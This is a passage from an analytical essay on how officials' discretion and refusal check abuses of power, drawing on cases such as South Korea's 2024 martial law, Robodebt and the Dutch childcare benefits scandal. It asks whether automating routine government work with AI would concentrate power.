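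Events in Germany soon tested the claim. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as chancellor. Senior ministry officials refused to take his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. A general strike shut down the city at the same time, and Kapp gave up after four days. Thirteen years later, much of the same civil service worked for Hitler, whom the president had legally appointed chancellor. The Dutch government had told its officials before the war to stay at their posts under an occupation if that served the population. In 1940 the German occupiers demanded that they declare whether they were Jewish. Nearly all signed, and the occupiers used the declarations to remove Jewish officials.

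Weber was therefore right about a good deal, but controlling the apparatus seems to take more than occupying its buildings. Officials obeyed people who had a legal title or whom their own government had told them to work under, and they resisted Kapp, who had neither the title nor the government's instruction behind him. This would protect a country from a usurper, but less so from a leader who holds office lawfully and then gives an unlawful order.

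### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops and police to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional power to demand that he lift it. Lawmakers got inside and voted to make that demand at about 01:02, and martial law ended roughly six hours after it began.

Colonel Kim Moon-sang delayed the army's helicopters by 40 minutes, according to the legal scholar Won (2025) in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. The helicopters needed his clearance to cross the airspace over Seoul, and he refused three times, starting at 22:46, because the people asking would not say clearly what the flight was for. They reached the Assembly at 23:40, which gave the soldiers aboard 82 minutes before the vote instead of about two hours.

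Military lawyers resisted too. When the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command ordered a search of the election commission's servers, his legal director and all six of her colleagues objected that it would be unlawful. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps told her superiors that the order she had received was illegal. Her corps sent no troops, though others did.

Lee Jin-woo, who led the Capital Defense Command, told lawmakers days later that he had asked his subordinates whether they could carry out Yoon's order. They answered that it was hard enough just to get in, according to The Korea Times (2024). About 40 of his 200 soldiers entered the grounds, and none reached the main building. The subordinates' answer could have been a refusal, an honest report about the crowd in the way, or both. A commander often can't tell which, so stalling is much safer than open defiance.

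Stories like these come largely from people with an interest in appearing to have behaved well. A better source is the verdict of 21 September 2026, in which a Seoul court with no wish to flatter the army sentenced Lee to 15 years in prison and four other commanders to between 9 and 18. *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년* (Choi, 2026) reports that the judges counted the lack of direct force in Lee's favour but attributed it to passive field officers and soldiers, as well as to the citizens who resisted.

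The trials have also documented that many officials went along with martial law. Special forces broke the Assembly's windows and cut its power, and their former commander, Kim Hyun-tae, was sentenced to 12 years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026). Courts convicted much of the cabinet, including the prime minister, who was sentenced to 15 years, according to ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026).

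Some officials carried out some orders and refused others. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, testified that he was ordered to arrest lawmakers, felt that "this is not right" and decided not to (Financial News, 2025). But he had sent hundreds of officers to the Assembly, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office for trying to keep lawmakers from the vote (Newsday, 2025). In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to 12 years in prison. It held that orders did not excuse officers who at least implicitly recognised an insurrection and still carried out its core tasks, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Insurrection Ringleader' Yoon Gets Life in First Trial*.

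Even the two officials best known for refusing to cooperate are now defendants. Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, became famous for revealing that Yoon had phoned him to demand help with arrests. Hong did not help. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun received a medal for telling troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge to the Assembly. One special prosecutor declined to charge either man, but a second indicted both on 19 August 2026, as Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘내부고발’ 홍장원, ‘회군 지시’ 조성현 재판행...내란특검 판단 뒤집혔다* reports. The second prosecutor alleges that Hong told his staff to set up contacts with the counterintelligence command and the police. Hong says he only passed on his director's instruction to compile some manuals.

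The case against Cho depends on what he told a major that night. According to the investigators, he said at about 01:04 that everyone in the Assembly had to be dragged out. At about 01:20 he said that something was strange and told the major to wait nearby. The first prosecutor gave most weight to the later instruction, while the second thinks Cho changed his mind only because the Assembly had already voted. Cho denies giving the earlier instruction and denies every charge.

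At Cho Sung-hyun's first hearing on 12 November, the presiding judge asked him why he thought citizens were blocking the doors against his soldiers. His lawyer answered that, in the confusion, Cho could not easily tell what was unlawful in his orders, according to OhmyNews' *'내란 가담 안했다'는 조성현에게 재판장이 건넨 질문*. The court has not ruled. Former President Yoon is appealing against a life sentence, and the appeal court will give its verdict on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

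It is hard to tell how much the officials mattered, because so much else went wrong for Yoon. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) describes how thousands of people blocked military vehicles and helped lawmakers over the walls. The court that convicted Yoon thought his measures were too crude to have been planned long in advance. He had also banned live ammunition, so no soldier had to decide whether to shoot. But a vote in the Assembly did not guarantee that martial law would end. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out that in 1952 a South Korean president ignored the Assembly's resolution to lift it. The reluctant officers seem to have made Yoon's attempt slower and weaker, but it is unclear whether it would have failed without them.

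### Officials under elected leaders who weaken democracy

Elected leaders who weaken democracy do it more often over several years than through a sudden coup attempt. They use appointments, budgets and orders that look nearly normal to officials. Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, is one of the most studied cases.

Some Brazilian officials resisted in public. Ricardo Galvão, the head of the national space research institute, defended its satellite data on deforestation against the president and lost his job in August 2019. Alexandre Saraiva, a police chief in the Amazon, accused the environment minister of obstructing an investigation into illegal logging, and his superiors replaced him almost immediately. In 2021 Luis Ricardo Miranda, who handled imports at the health ministry, told a Senate inquiry about pressure to approve a suspicious vaccine purchase, and the government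 suspended the contract within days.

These three are famous because they were unusual. Story, Lotta and Tavares (2023), in *(Mis)Led by an Outsider*, studied how federal officials experienced the outsiders whom the government appointed to manage them. The officials' accounts linked these managers with abusive supervision, and the abuse with silence and disengagement. This evidence is limited because officials may describe a manager they dislike politically as abusive, and few will admit to sabotage. Still, it suggests that pressure led many officials to withdraw. An official who withdraws may slow a harmful project, but also stops warning anyone about it.

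Officials' power to refuse orders is a poor defence against neglect. A leader who wants someone arrested needs officers to act, but one who wants illegal loggers left alone only needs them to do nothing. Refusing orders does not help an inspector who has lost the budget she needs to reach the forest. In the Amazon, annual deforestation rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in the year before Bolsonaro's election to about 13,000 in 2021, while his government weakened the enforcement of environmental law.

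After Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election, he talked to the commanders of the armed forces about ways to stay in power. The heads of the army and the air force later testified that they had refused to support him. According to the Supreme Court, the head of the navy offered his forces. In September 2025 the court sentenced Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison. The agreement of two or three commanders seems to have mattered more at that moment than that of Brazil's hundreds of thousands of other soldiers and civil servants.

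### When officials complied

History gives plenty of reasons not to count on officials to refuse orders. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) examines a battalion of German reserve policemen, using postwar interrogations of 210 of them. On 13 July 1942, in the Polish town of Józefów, their commander ordered them to kill the town's Jewish women, children and old people, but offered to excuse any of the older policemen who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of the nearly 500 men accepted immediately. Others slipped away later, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of those called on to shoot carried on until they had killed some 1,500 people. They knew what the order was for and could refuse it without serious punishment.

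East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed cooperation on a much larger scale. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 unofficial informants, together roughly one for every 60 of the country's 16 million or so inhabitants. Throughout the Stasi's existence, enough people agreed to serve, out of conviction, ambition, fear or the hope of a favour.

Yet the number also shows how expensive such a regime was to run. Every informant needed a handler, and every handler needed an office, a salary and some reason to stay loyal. When 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces held back, and within weeks the state could no longer rely on the people who worked for it. A system that could listen to every telephone call and summarise it without informants would avoid that expense and would not depend on the loyalty of informants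 and handlers.

A leader can also look for willing people. Scharpf and Gläßel (2020), in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, compared the careers of 4,287 Argentine army officers who served around the time of the last dictatorship. Officers who had done badly early on were more likely to end up in the secret police. Their ordinary careers had stalled, and unpleasant work offered them another way up. In a related case, South Korean prosecutors allege that the counterintelligence command screened generals in the months before martial law and kept those who opposed it from promotion (Financial News, 2026).

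### The argument that needing many people disperses power

Even so, many writers regard the need for human cooperation as one of the main protections against tyranny. The sixteenth-century French judge Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has no more hands or eyes than anyone else, except those his subjects lend him. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans*, describe the civil service as "ballast" whose numbers and continuity resist sudden change. Laws always leave room for judgment, and in a human system that judgment is spread over many people, most of whom stay in their jobs longer than any president. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, gives the South Korean commanders as an example of a check that would disappear if AI systems replaced officials and soldiers.

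A leader can do very little alone, so a large abuse requires many people to act, and each of them can refuse to help. The leader must persuade, pay or frighten enough of them, and this gets harder as the order becomes more outrageous. By the definition used here, power over the abuse stays dispersed as long as their agreement is needed.

In the invented tax office, a minister who wanted to persecute 100,000 donors to the opposition would need half the staff to spend the whole year on it, at 40 audits each, and word would get out. Persecuting 1,000 donors would take only 25 auditors. Among a staff of 5,000, the minister could probably find 25 who are ambitious, frightened or members of the same party. A large human staff therefore protects well against mass persecution but poorly against the persecution of a few people, who might include every leading journalist in the country.

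How the work is arranged matters as much as the number of workers. The 25 auditors are interchangeable, so if one refuses, the minister asks another. Colonel Kim was not interchangeable, because no helicopter could fly over Seoul without his clearance, and neither was the head of the IRS in 1972. An office where three people must each approve an audit of a political figure could protect donors better than one where any of 5,000 auditors can start one alone.

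The argument also assumes that officials differ. If they all reacted to an order the same way, asking more officials would add nothing. The 1st Corps stayed in barracks while other corps went, at least partly because of what one lieutenant colonel told her superiors. Differences also let refusal spread. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, volunteers gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks to a stranger because a researcher told them to. In one version, 26 of 40 continued to the highest voltage. When two actors posing as colleagues refused to go on, only 4 of 40 did. But a varied staff includes willing people as well as reluctant ones, and a leader with time to choose can promote the willing. Whether AI systems that share the same training would differ at all depends on how they are built.

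Officials must also be able to see what an order is for. Won's officers refused when a request made no sense or plainly broke the law. Colonel Cho's defence is that he could not tell what his order was for. He said at one stage that he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill, according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. Whether or not the court believes him, organisations often hide the purpose of work by dividing it up. When Milgram's volunteers did only a supporting task while somebody else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 continued to the end. An auditor who receives 40 ordinary-looking files cannot know that they all belong to donors unless she discusses them with her colleagues.

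Officials also need to be able to bear the consequences of refusing, which is easier with secure tenure, savings and a union than on a contract that ends soon. The South Korean cases add a complication, since partial refusal may end in prison. Seoul Shinmun's *공로자·피해자에서 가담자로”… 내란 특검 무혐의 줄줄이 뒤집은 종합 특검, 법원 판단은* (2026) reports that the former heads of the fire service face trial for passing on an order to help cut power and water to five media outlets, although an earlier prosecutor had regarded them as victims of an improper instruction. Harsh treatment may lead future officers to refuse at once, but it may also give an officer who has already begun to obey little reason to stop. Józefów shows that letting people refuse without serious penalty is not enough if most people would rather not leave the work to their comrades.

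### What discretion costs citizens and voters

Most people encounter official discretion in routine matters such as licensing, though those who praise independent-minded officials usually picture a colonel resisting a coup. In *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, Bertrand, Djankov, Hanna and Mullainathan (2007) randomly assigned licence applicants in Delhi to three groups: one was offered a bonus for getting a licence quickly, one received free driving lessons, and one received neither. The bonus group were more likely to get licences, but also more likely to pay extra money through private agents and to get a licence without being able to drive. Officials failed applicants in the driving test with little regard for their skill, which drove people to the agents. The rules gave officials no discretion in this supposedly routine task, but they created some, which they or their intermediaries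 could then sell.

Officials have also used discretion for far worse purposes. In Mississippi before 1965, anyone registering to vote had to interpret a passage of the state constitution to the satisfaction of a local registrar. The registrar chose the passage and judged the answer, and could fail a Black teacher and pass a white man who could barely read. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended such tests and allowed federal examiners to register voters. The share of Black adults registered to vote in Mississippi rose from about 7% to about 60% in two years.

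Dispersing power does not guarantee freedom. In Mississippi, dozens of county registrars had the power to exclude Black voters, and Congress freed those voters by taking that power away from all the registrars. A distant government that applies one rule may be far less oppressive to people than a local official who knows them. Central control helped in Mississippi because Congress used it to include people, but the same authority can also impose a bad rule everywhere, with no sympathetic registrar left to soften it.

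Voters also have grounds for complaint, because they elect governments but not auditors. If a party wins an election on a promise to stop pursuing poor claimants and investigate large companies instead, auditors who have spent 20 years on small returns may carry on much as before, even if they aren't hostile to the change. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, combined American federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to compare the same procurement officers under presidents of their own party and of the other. Contracts ran further over budget and finished later when the officer and the president were on opposite sides. The researchers interpret this as a loss of motivation more than as sabotage. An elected government can thus get worse work from a permanent staff even when its orders are legal.

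Schneier and Sanders grant that AI could in theory let new leaders carry out their voters' wishes quickly. But they fear that an authoritarian would benefit from the same speed, because changing an AI system's instructions is much easier than replacing tens of thousands of people.

One reply is that officials should obey lawful orders they dislike and refuse only unlawful ones, as most civil services teach in some form. This rule works well for a search that plainly violates the constitution. It works much less well where lawyers disagree, because an official who dislikes a policy will be most tempted to claim a legal doubt there. Requiring officials to refuse openly and give reasons helps. If a military lawyer writes that a search is illegal, the minister and the public can respond, and a court can overrule her. An official who blocks an order by quietly losing the file avoids that scrutiny,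 whether she wants to protect a dissident or to keep working the way she is used to.

Delay also harms some orders more than others. A housing programme that starts six months late will still house people. Yoon had to stop the Assembly from voting that night, so a 40-minute delay in the air over Seoul could do serious damage to his plan. Slow officials do the most harm to a leader who needs to finish before courts or lawmakers can react, and less to a government with an ordinary programme and four years in office. But officials who can hold up an ordinary programme for six months may be able to hold it up until the next election, and the people who voted for it may by then have received nothing from it.

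## The argument that routine work can be automated without concentrating power

A prosecutor, an auditor and a colonel all have choices to make, which is why it matters who replaces them. Many government workers have almost none. A clerk who renews driving licences must issue one to anybody who meets the requirements, however much she dislikes the applicant. It seems to follow that a government could give her work to AI without giving anyone more power. Set out in steps, the argument is:

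1. Power over the people who use a service lies in discretion. An official has power over an applicant only if the official can choose the outcome.
2. A routine task contains no discretion, because the rules and the facts fix its outcome.
3. Giving a task to a new worker transfers only the power that the old worker had.
4. Automating routine tasks therefore moves no power, whether a service handles a hundred of them or a hundred million.

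The first premise is too strong for enforcement, since a tax office can gain power over filers just by fining everyone who breaks the rules. The premise is more plausible for things people ask the state for, such as licences, certificates and pensions.

### Ministerial duties

American courts call an official's duty *ministerial* when the law fixes what she must do, and *discretionary* when it lets her use her own judgment. In *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), the Supreme Court described a ministerial duty as one in which "nothing is left to discretion". If an official refuses to act, a judge can order her to perform a ministerial duty, but when the duty is discretionary, the judge can usually only order her to make a decision, without telling her what to decide.

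The leading case concerned the post office, then one of the largest organisations in the country. In the 1830s Congress told the postmaster general, Amos Kendall, to credit some mail contractors with whatever sum a Treasury lawyer found they were owed. The lawyer decided on about $162,000, but Kendall thought this was too much and credited about $122,000. In 1838 the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring him to credit the rest. It held that he had no say over the payment and that the president could not authorise him to withhold it.

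An official can refuse to do a task even when the law gives them no choice. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences because she objected to same-sex marriage. After about two months a federal judge jailed her for contempt, and her deputies issued licences the next morning. The task was routine in the sense that the deputies issued the same licences Davis should have issued. If a machine had issued them, Davis could not have made anyone wait.

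It would sometimes have been better if officials had refused to do routine work. In 1941 the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered Jews to register, and municipal offices processed about 160,000 declarations, which later helped the occupiers find people to deport. Recording a declaration took no judgment, and very few clerks seem to have refused. Automating such a registry would remove a protection that officials seldom provided, but it would still reduce the number of people whose agreement a government needs, so the third premise isn't quite true even of purely routine work.

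### The case for fixed rules

Automation also draws support from the older idea that people are freer under fixed rules than under officials who judge each case. The English jurist A. V. Dicey, in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), contrasted the rule of law with government by people with wide discretionary powers. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave a practical reason for preferring rules. People can plan around a rule they know in advance, but not around an official whose orders they cannot predict.

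Hayek warned that the welfare state's officials could become "a self-willed and uncontrollable apparatus before which the individual is helpless". Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, point out that anyone who fears this should welcome an automated office, because it leaves little room for an official's whims or prejudices. Some political philosophers go further and argue that automation can make people more equal, because nobody has to depend on another person's goodwill.

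But Hayek's defence applies only to rules that people can know beforehand. People can't plan around a secret rule, however consistently a computer applies it. Even a public rule can be cruel or fail to fit somebody's circumstances. Bovens and Zouridis argue that excessive rigidity is a kind of arbitrariness, because it ignores facts that matter to a just decision. An official who can make an exception for a grieving family can also make one for her cousin, and a government that prevents such favouritism usually prevents the compassion too.

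### How much of the work is routine

The estimate of a billion British government transactions a year comes from the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for AI. Its 2024 paper *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, by Straub, Hashem and colleagues, estimated that 377 online central government services handled about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of these were checks on whether a vehicle is taxed, which only look up a record and involve no decision about anyone.

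The 201 services that require an official decision handle 143 million transactions a year, which is the more useful figure. The researchers listed the tasks each service seemed to involve, about seven on average, and classed each task as routine or non-routine. They counted a service as highly automatable if at least three-quarters of its tasks were routine. Such services handled 84% of these transactions, or about 120 million. Saving one minute on each would free about 1,200 years of full-time work annually.

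These figures measure how much of the work is routine, which is a poor guide to how much discretion officials have. The most common tasks were recording, checking and filing information. Suppose a visa service involves seven such tasks and an eighth in which an official judges whether the applicant is telling the truth. The service would score 88% and count as highly automatable, although all the official's power lies in the eighth task. The argument clearly applies only to the 66 services in which every task was routine, and even for those, the researchers worked mostly from public web pages, without help from the staff who run the services.

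Straub and colleagues do not claim that AI could directly replace those staff. In their results, all 20 services run by the two driving agencies passed the three-quarters mark, while benefits, childcare and national security were among the least automatable topics. Services changed so often that the researchers found a recorded or published volume for only 118 of the 377. Each time a government redesigns a service, someone has to turn the new rules into computer instructions.

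### From the counter to the design office

The main objection to the argument is that whoever writes those instructions gains discretion. Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation moves discretion from the officials who meet the public to the people who design the system. They describe three stages of this shift, building on Lipsky's idea of street-level bureaucracy.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
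|---|---|---|---|
| Part that people play in individual cases | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
| Staff at the centre of the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion left to those who carry out the rules | Ample | Little | None |

Dutch student grants went through all three stages. Officials originally used their own judgment to decide whether a student was gifted and poor enough, and they often knew the students personally. They gave women less on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that he could pay for his own education. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Each time a computer took over a step, the office had to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s, an official did little more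 than press a button to accept the computer's decision.

A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail. Staff typed in the forms, the computer determined and printed the result, and a person considered the case only if the student objected. From the late 1990s, students increasingly entered their own data, so the typing jobs began to disappear too.

Speeding fines changed faster. Before 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge decided the remaining cases. Not much usually happened to drivers who still did not pay. Under the new system, cameras photographed number plates and a central agency sent out fixed fines without any human involvement. The new law no longer let prosecutors reduce a fine when a driver showed that a road sign had been missing. At first the penalty notice did not give the agency's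 telephone number.

Both changes removed a good deal of unfairness, but someone still had to decide what each vague word in the law meant and which facts the computer would require. For example, the designers of the student-grant system had to translate the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm. An administrative court later rejected their interpretation, which shows that the law had not fixed the outcome.

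The second premise is therefore weaker than it looks, since a task may be routine only because somebody has already made the difficult choices. Suppose a benefit is lower for people who are "living with a partner", and 500 officers apply this phrase to a million claimants. Half the officers count three nights a week as living together and half do not. A minister who wants three nights to count everywhere must persuade the 250 officers who disagree. If a designer writes the three-night rule into the software, it applies to all million claimants, and only the designer and whoever approves the design need to agree.

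Unlike an officer, the designer never meets the claimants, so she cannot easily favour a friend or punish an enemy unless she writes a special exception. Her mistakes are also easier to correct in bulk. If a court overruled her "three nights" rule, it could help every claimant, whereas overruling one strict officer would help only that officer's claimants.

### Automated and artificial discretion

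Eighteen years later, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, looked at how these offices had developed. Computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014, and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Fraud-risk rules picked out the remaining returns for officials to examine. The officials still had discretion over these returns but no longer chose which ones they saw.

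The offices had also come to rely on one another's data. The tax office's figure for a person's income went into a national database, which other agencies used to decide what that person could receive. An error could therefore spread well beyond the office that made it, and it was hard to correct. In some systems, staff could not delete a wrong entry and could only attach a note saying it was wrong. Years of additions had left the software so tangled that even computer specialists could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the code.

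Formally, ministers and senior managers had to approve each new application or link between agencies. Zouridis and colleagues think developers and data analysts nevertheless have a lot of freedom in practice, because a Dutch parliamentary inquiry found that political control of such projects was quite limited. But they admit that nobody has studied these relationships systematically. It isn't clear whether designers usually get their way when a minister disagrees, or whether ministers don't care about most of what designers decide.

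Other researchers doubt that front-line staff always lose discretion. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI redistributes discretion among the levels of an organisation, and can give officials better information for difficult cases. In the Spanish region of Valencia, a system called SALER flags possible irregularities in public purchasing, and civil servants can investigate or ignore each flag. They keep their judgment over the contracts that SALER flags, but the system gives them no reason to look at the ones it misses.

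In 2019 Matthew Young, Justin Bullock and Jesse Lecy introduced the term *artificial discretion* for AI that assists or replaces an official's judgment. They thought it best suited to tasks that need little discretion, which fits the argument from routine. However, newer AI systems make it harder to separate applying a rule from interpreting it. Designers of older software had to write down what counted as income, for example. A language model can read the statute and decide what a vague word means in each case, so its designer may not know how it interprets the word until someone tests it.

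Such a model may also be less reliable on unusual cases. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that training a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations. A passport office that handled five million applications with 99.9% accuracy would get 5,000 wrong. If the errors were random, each person affected would probably have their next application handled correctly, but if they fell on people with unusual names or family histories, the same people could be wrongly refused at every renewal.

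### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one bad choice to hundreds of thousands of people. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. Its core calculation divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly earnings. The scheme used no AI in the modern sense, as the lawyer Raymond Sun notes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

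People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a yearly figure. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes, the system spread that figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the system asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and the agency demanded the money back from anyone who did not. The scheme covered earnings as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left years before.

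Suppose a woman works for half the tax year at A$2,000 a fortnight and earns A$26,000. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts A$1,000 as undeclared income for each fortnight on benefit. If the rules reduce the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she receives a demand for A$6,500 even though she owes nothing. The method works only for people with steady earnings, and Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits have irregular work. Students were especially likely to get a wrong result because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

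By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. The department had previously made about that many checks a year. Estimates of the total depend on what is counted. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, while Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* gives A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. When a federal judge approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. The government repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million more, including legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

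The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Averaging did not follow the method of calculating income that the Social Security Act required, and lawyers at the social services department had warned in 2014 that it might be unlawful. Yet ministers approved the scheme on a proposal that mentioned neither the legal problem nor averaging, the scheme's most important rule. The proposal went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 as one of 51 from the same portfolio.

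Outside checks failed too. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the system was operating within the law. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another official, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015.

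Some people appealed successfully. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an averaged figure did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his decision in a higher court and continued to use averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with similar debts had little chance of learning about the ruling. The scheme continued until the government's chief legal adviser concluded in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful.

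### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked their claims later. From about 2005 it interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the cost were entitled to nothing. Suppose childcare cost a family €10,000, of which the state paid €9,000, and the parents could prove only €900 of their €1,000 share. The tax office would have demanded all €9,000 back, whereas a proportionate rule would have asked for about €90.

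The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation for years, but in October 2019 it ruled that the law allowed a proportionate approach. Officials and judges had treated the decision as routine when it was not.

The tax office used automation mainly to choose whom to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it used a self-learning model from 2013 to give applications a risk score, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications, but nobody told them why the model had picked those families. Other families came under suspicion without any model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the allowances of about 300 families because they used the same childminding agency.

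In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned a month later. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many had lost homes, jobs or marriages while trying to repay money they did not owe.

### What automation added

People wrote the rules that caused most of the harm, and officials could have applied them by hand. Robodebt's income averaging only required dividing by 26, and Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, lists a "Manual Intervention Process" among the scheme's early forms. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule didn't need a computer either. RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* quotes the economist Nataliya Ilyushina, who blames human misjudgment of what the machine could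 do. Making people disprove their debts and hiding the legal advice were also policy decisions.

Automation made the Australian policy much faster and removed the people most likely to notice what was wrong. The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the main automated phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). An officer who had to telephone a claimant's former employer would soon have learned that the job ended in December. According to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, the letters did not explain the basis of the debt, so people struggled to show what was wrong with it. In the Dutch case, the model mainly directed suspicion towards certain families without giving reasons.

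The Dutch case shows that keeping officials in the process is not enough. Officials stopped the payments, demanded the money back and rejected the appeals. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on Dutch welfare decisions which found that most errors occurred where software supported only part of a decision and officials relied on it too much. They suggest that a screen-level office may be the worst of the three.

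*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) uses the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears. It argues that ethics sinks result from choices about how to design the technology and the institution, and are not an inevitable effect of using AI. Robodebt largely supports this argument. Investigators could eventually identify who had misled whom because the people involved had left emails and legal advice behind, but this took more than a decade from the first legal warning.

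### Five conditions

The argument from routine holds when nobody can use the automated system to get their own choice past the people it affects. Five conditions would do much to ensure this.

The rule must be public, because if only the operator knows it, nobody else can tell whether the system is applying it. The public version must include the software's definitions and calculations as well as the statute. In Australia, for example, the software divided by 26, a step the statute did not mention. Bovens and Zouridis proposed in 2002 that agencies put their decision trees online. The Royal Commission recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language and make their algorithms available to independent experts.

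**Somebody other than the operator makes the rule.** The agency that runs a system benefits from rules that save it work or bring in money. Parliament can write the law, but the agency's designers still have to interpret it. Bovens and Zouridis therefore want parliament to review how a new law will be turned into software before the agency uses that software. Such a review would at least have shown the Cabinet that Robodebt relied on averages.

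**Outsiders can check the outcomes.** They need their own access to the evidence. In the Robodebt case, the Ombudsman relied partly on officials who misled him. An auditor could have checked the scheme with little work by drawing 200 debts at random, obtaining the payslips and recalculating each debt. The Royal Commission recommended a body with power to audit automated decisions. The Australian government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle, but on this one it promised only to consider the idea, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

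**Citizens can appeal to a person.** That person must be able to change the result and, if the rule is wrong, get it changed for everyone else. Carney could change individual results but could not get the rule changed, while the Dutch judges had both powers and for years did not use them. People also need a way to raise facts that the designers did not foresee. Bovens and Zouridis suggest hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the rule when it produces a plainly unjust result. These clauses bring back some discretion, but only after a citizen asks for it.

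**The system does not choose whom to pursue.** Choosing whom to audit is not routine, because two competent auditors could reasonably pick entirely different people. It also gives an operator a lawful way to harm someone, since even an investigation that finds nothing takes up the target's time and money.

A service that met all five conditions could still make mistakes, and its staff could no longer refuse to apply a cruel law. The conditions also assume that the system follows the published rule and does only the job it was given, as in the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build AI as a set of bounded services.

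### Renewing a passport and choosing an audit

Passport renewal meets the five conditions in an ordinary democracy, while choosing whom to audit fails most of them.

| Condition | Renewing a passport | Choosing whom to audit |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is public | Yes. The office publishes what applicants must supply. | No. Evaders could use a published rule to avoid attention. |
| Somebody else makes it | Yes, if law or published policy sets the grounds for refusal. | Rarely. Tax offices usually write their own risk rules. |
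| Outsiders can check outcomes | Yes. They can compare each file with the rule. | Partly. Nobody knows what the audits that never happened would have found. |
| Citizens can appeal to a person | Yes, if the office keeps staff who can overturn a refusal. | Usually against the bill, but not against being chosen. |
| The system does not choose whom to pursue | Yes. Applicants come to the office. | No. Choosing is the whole task. |

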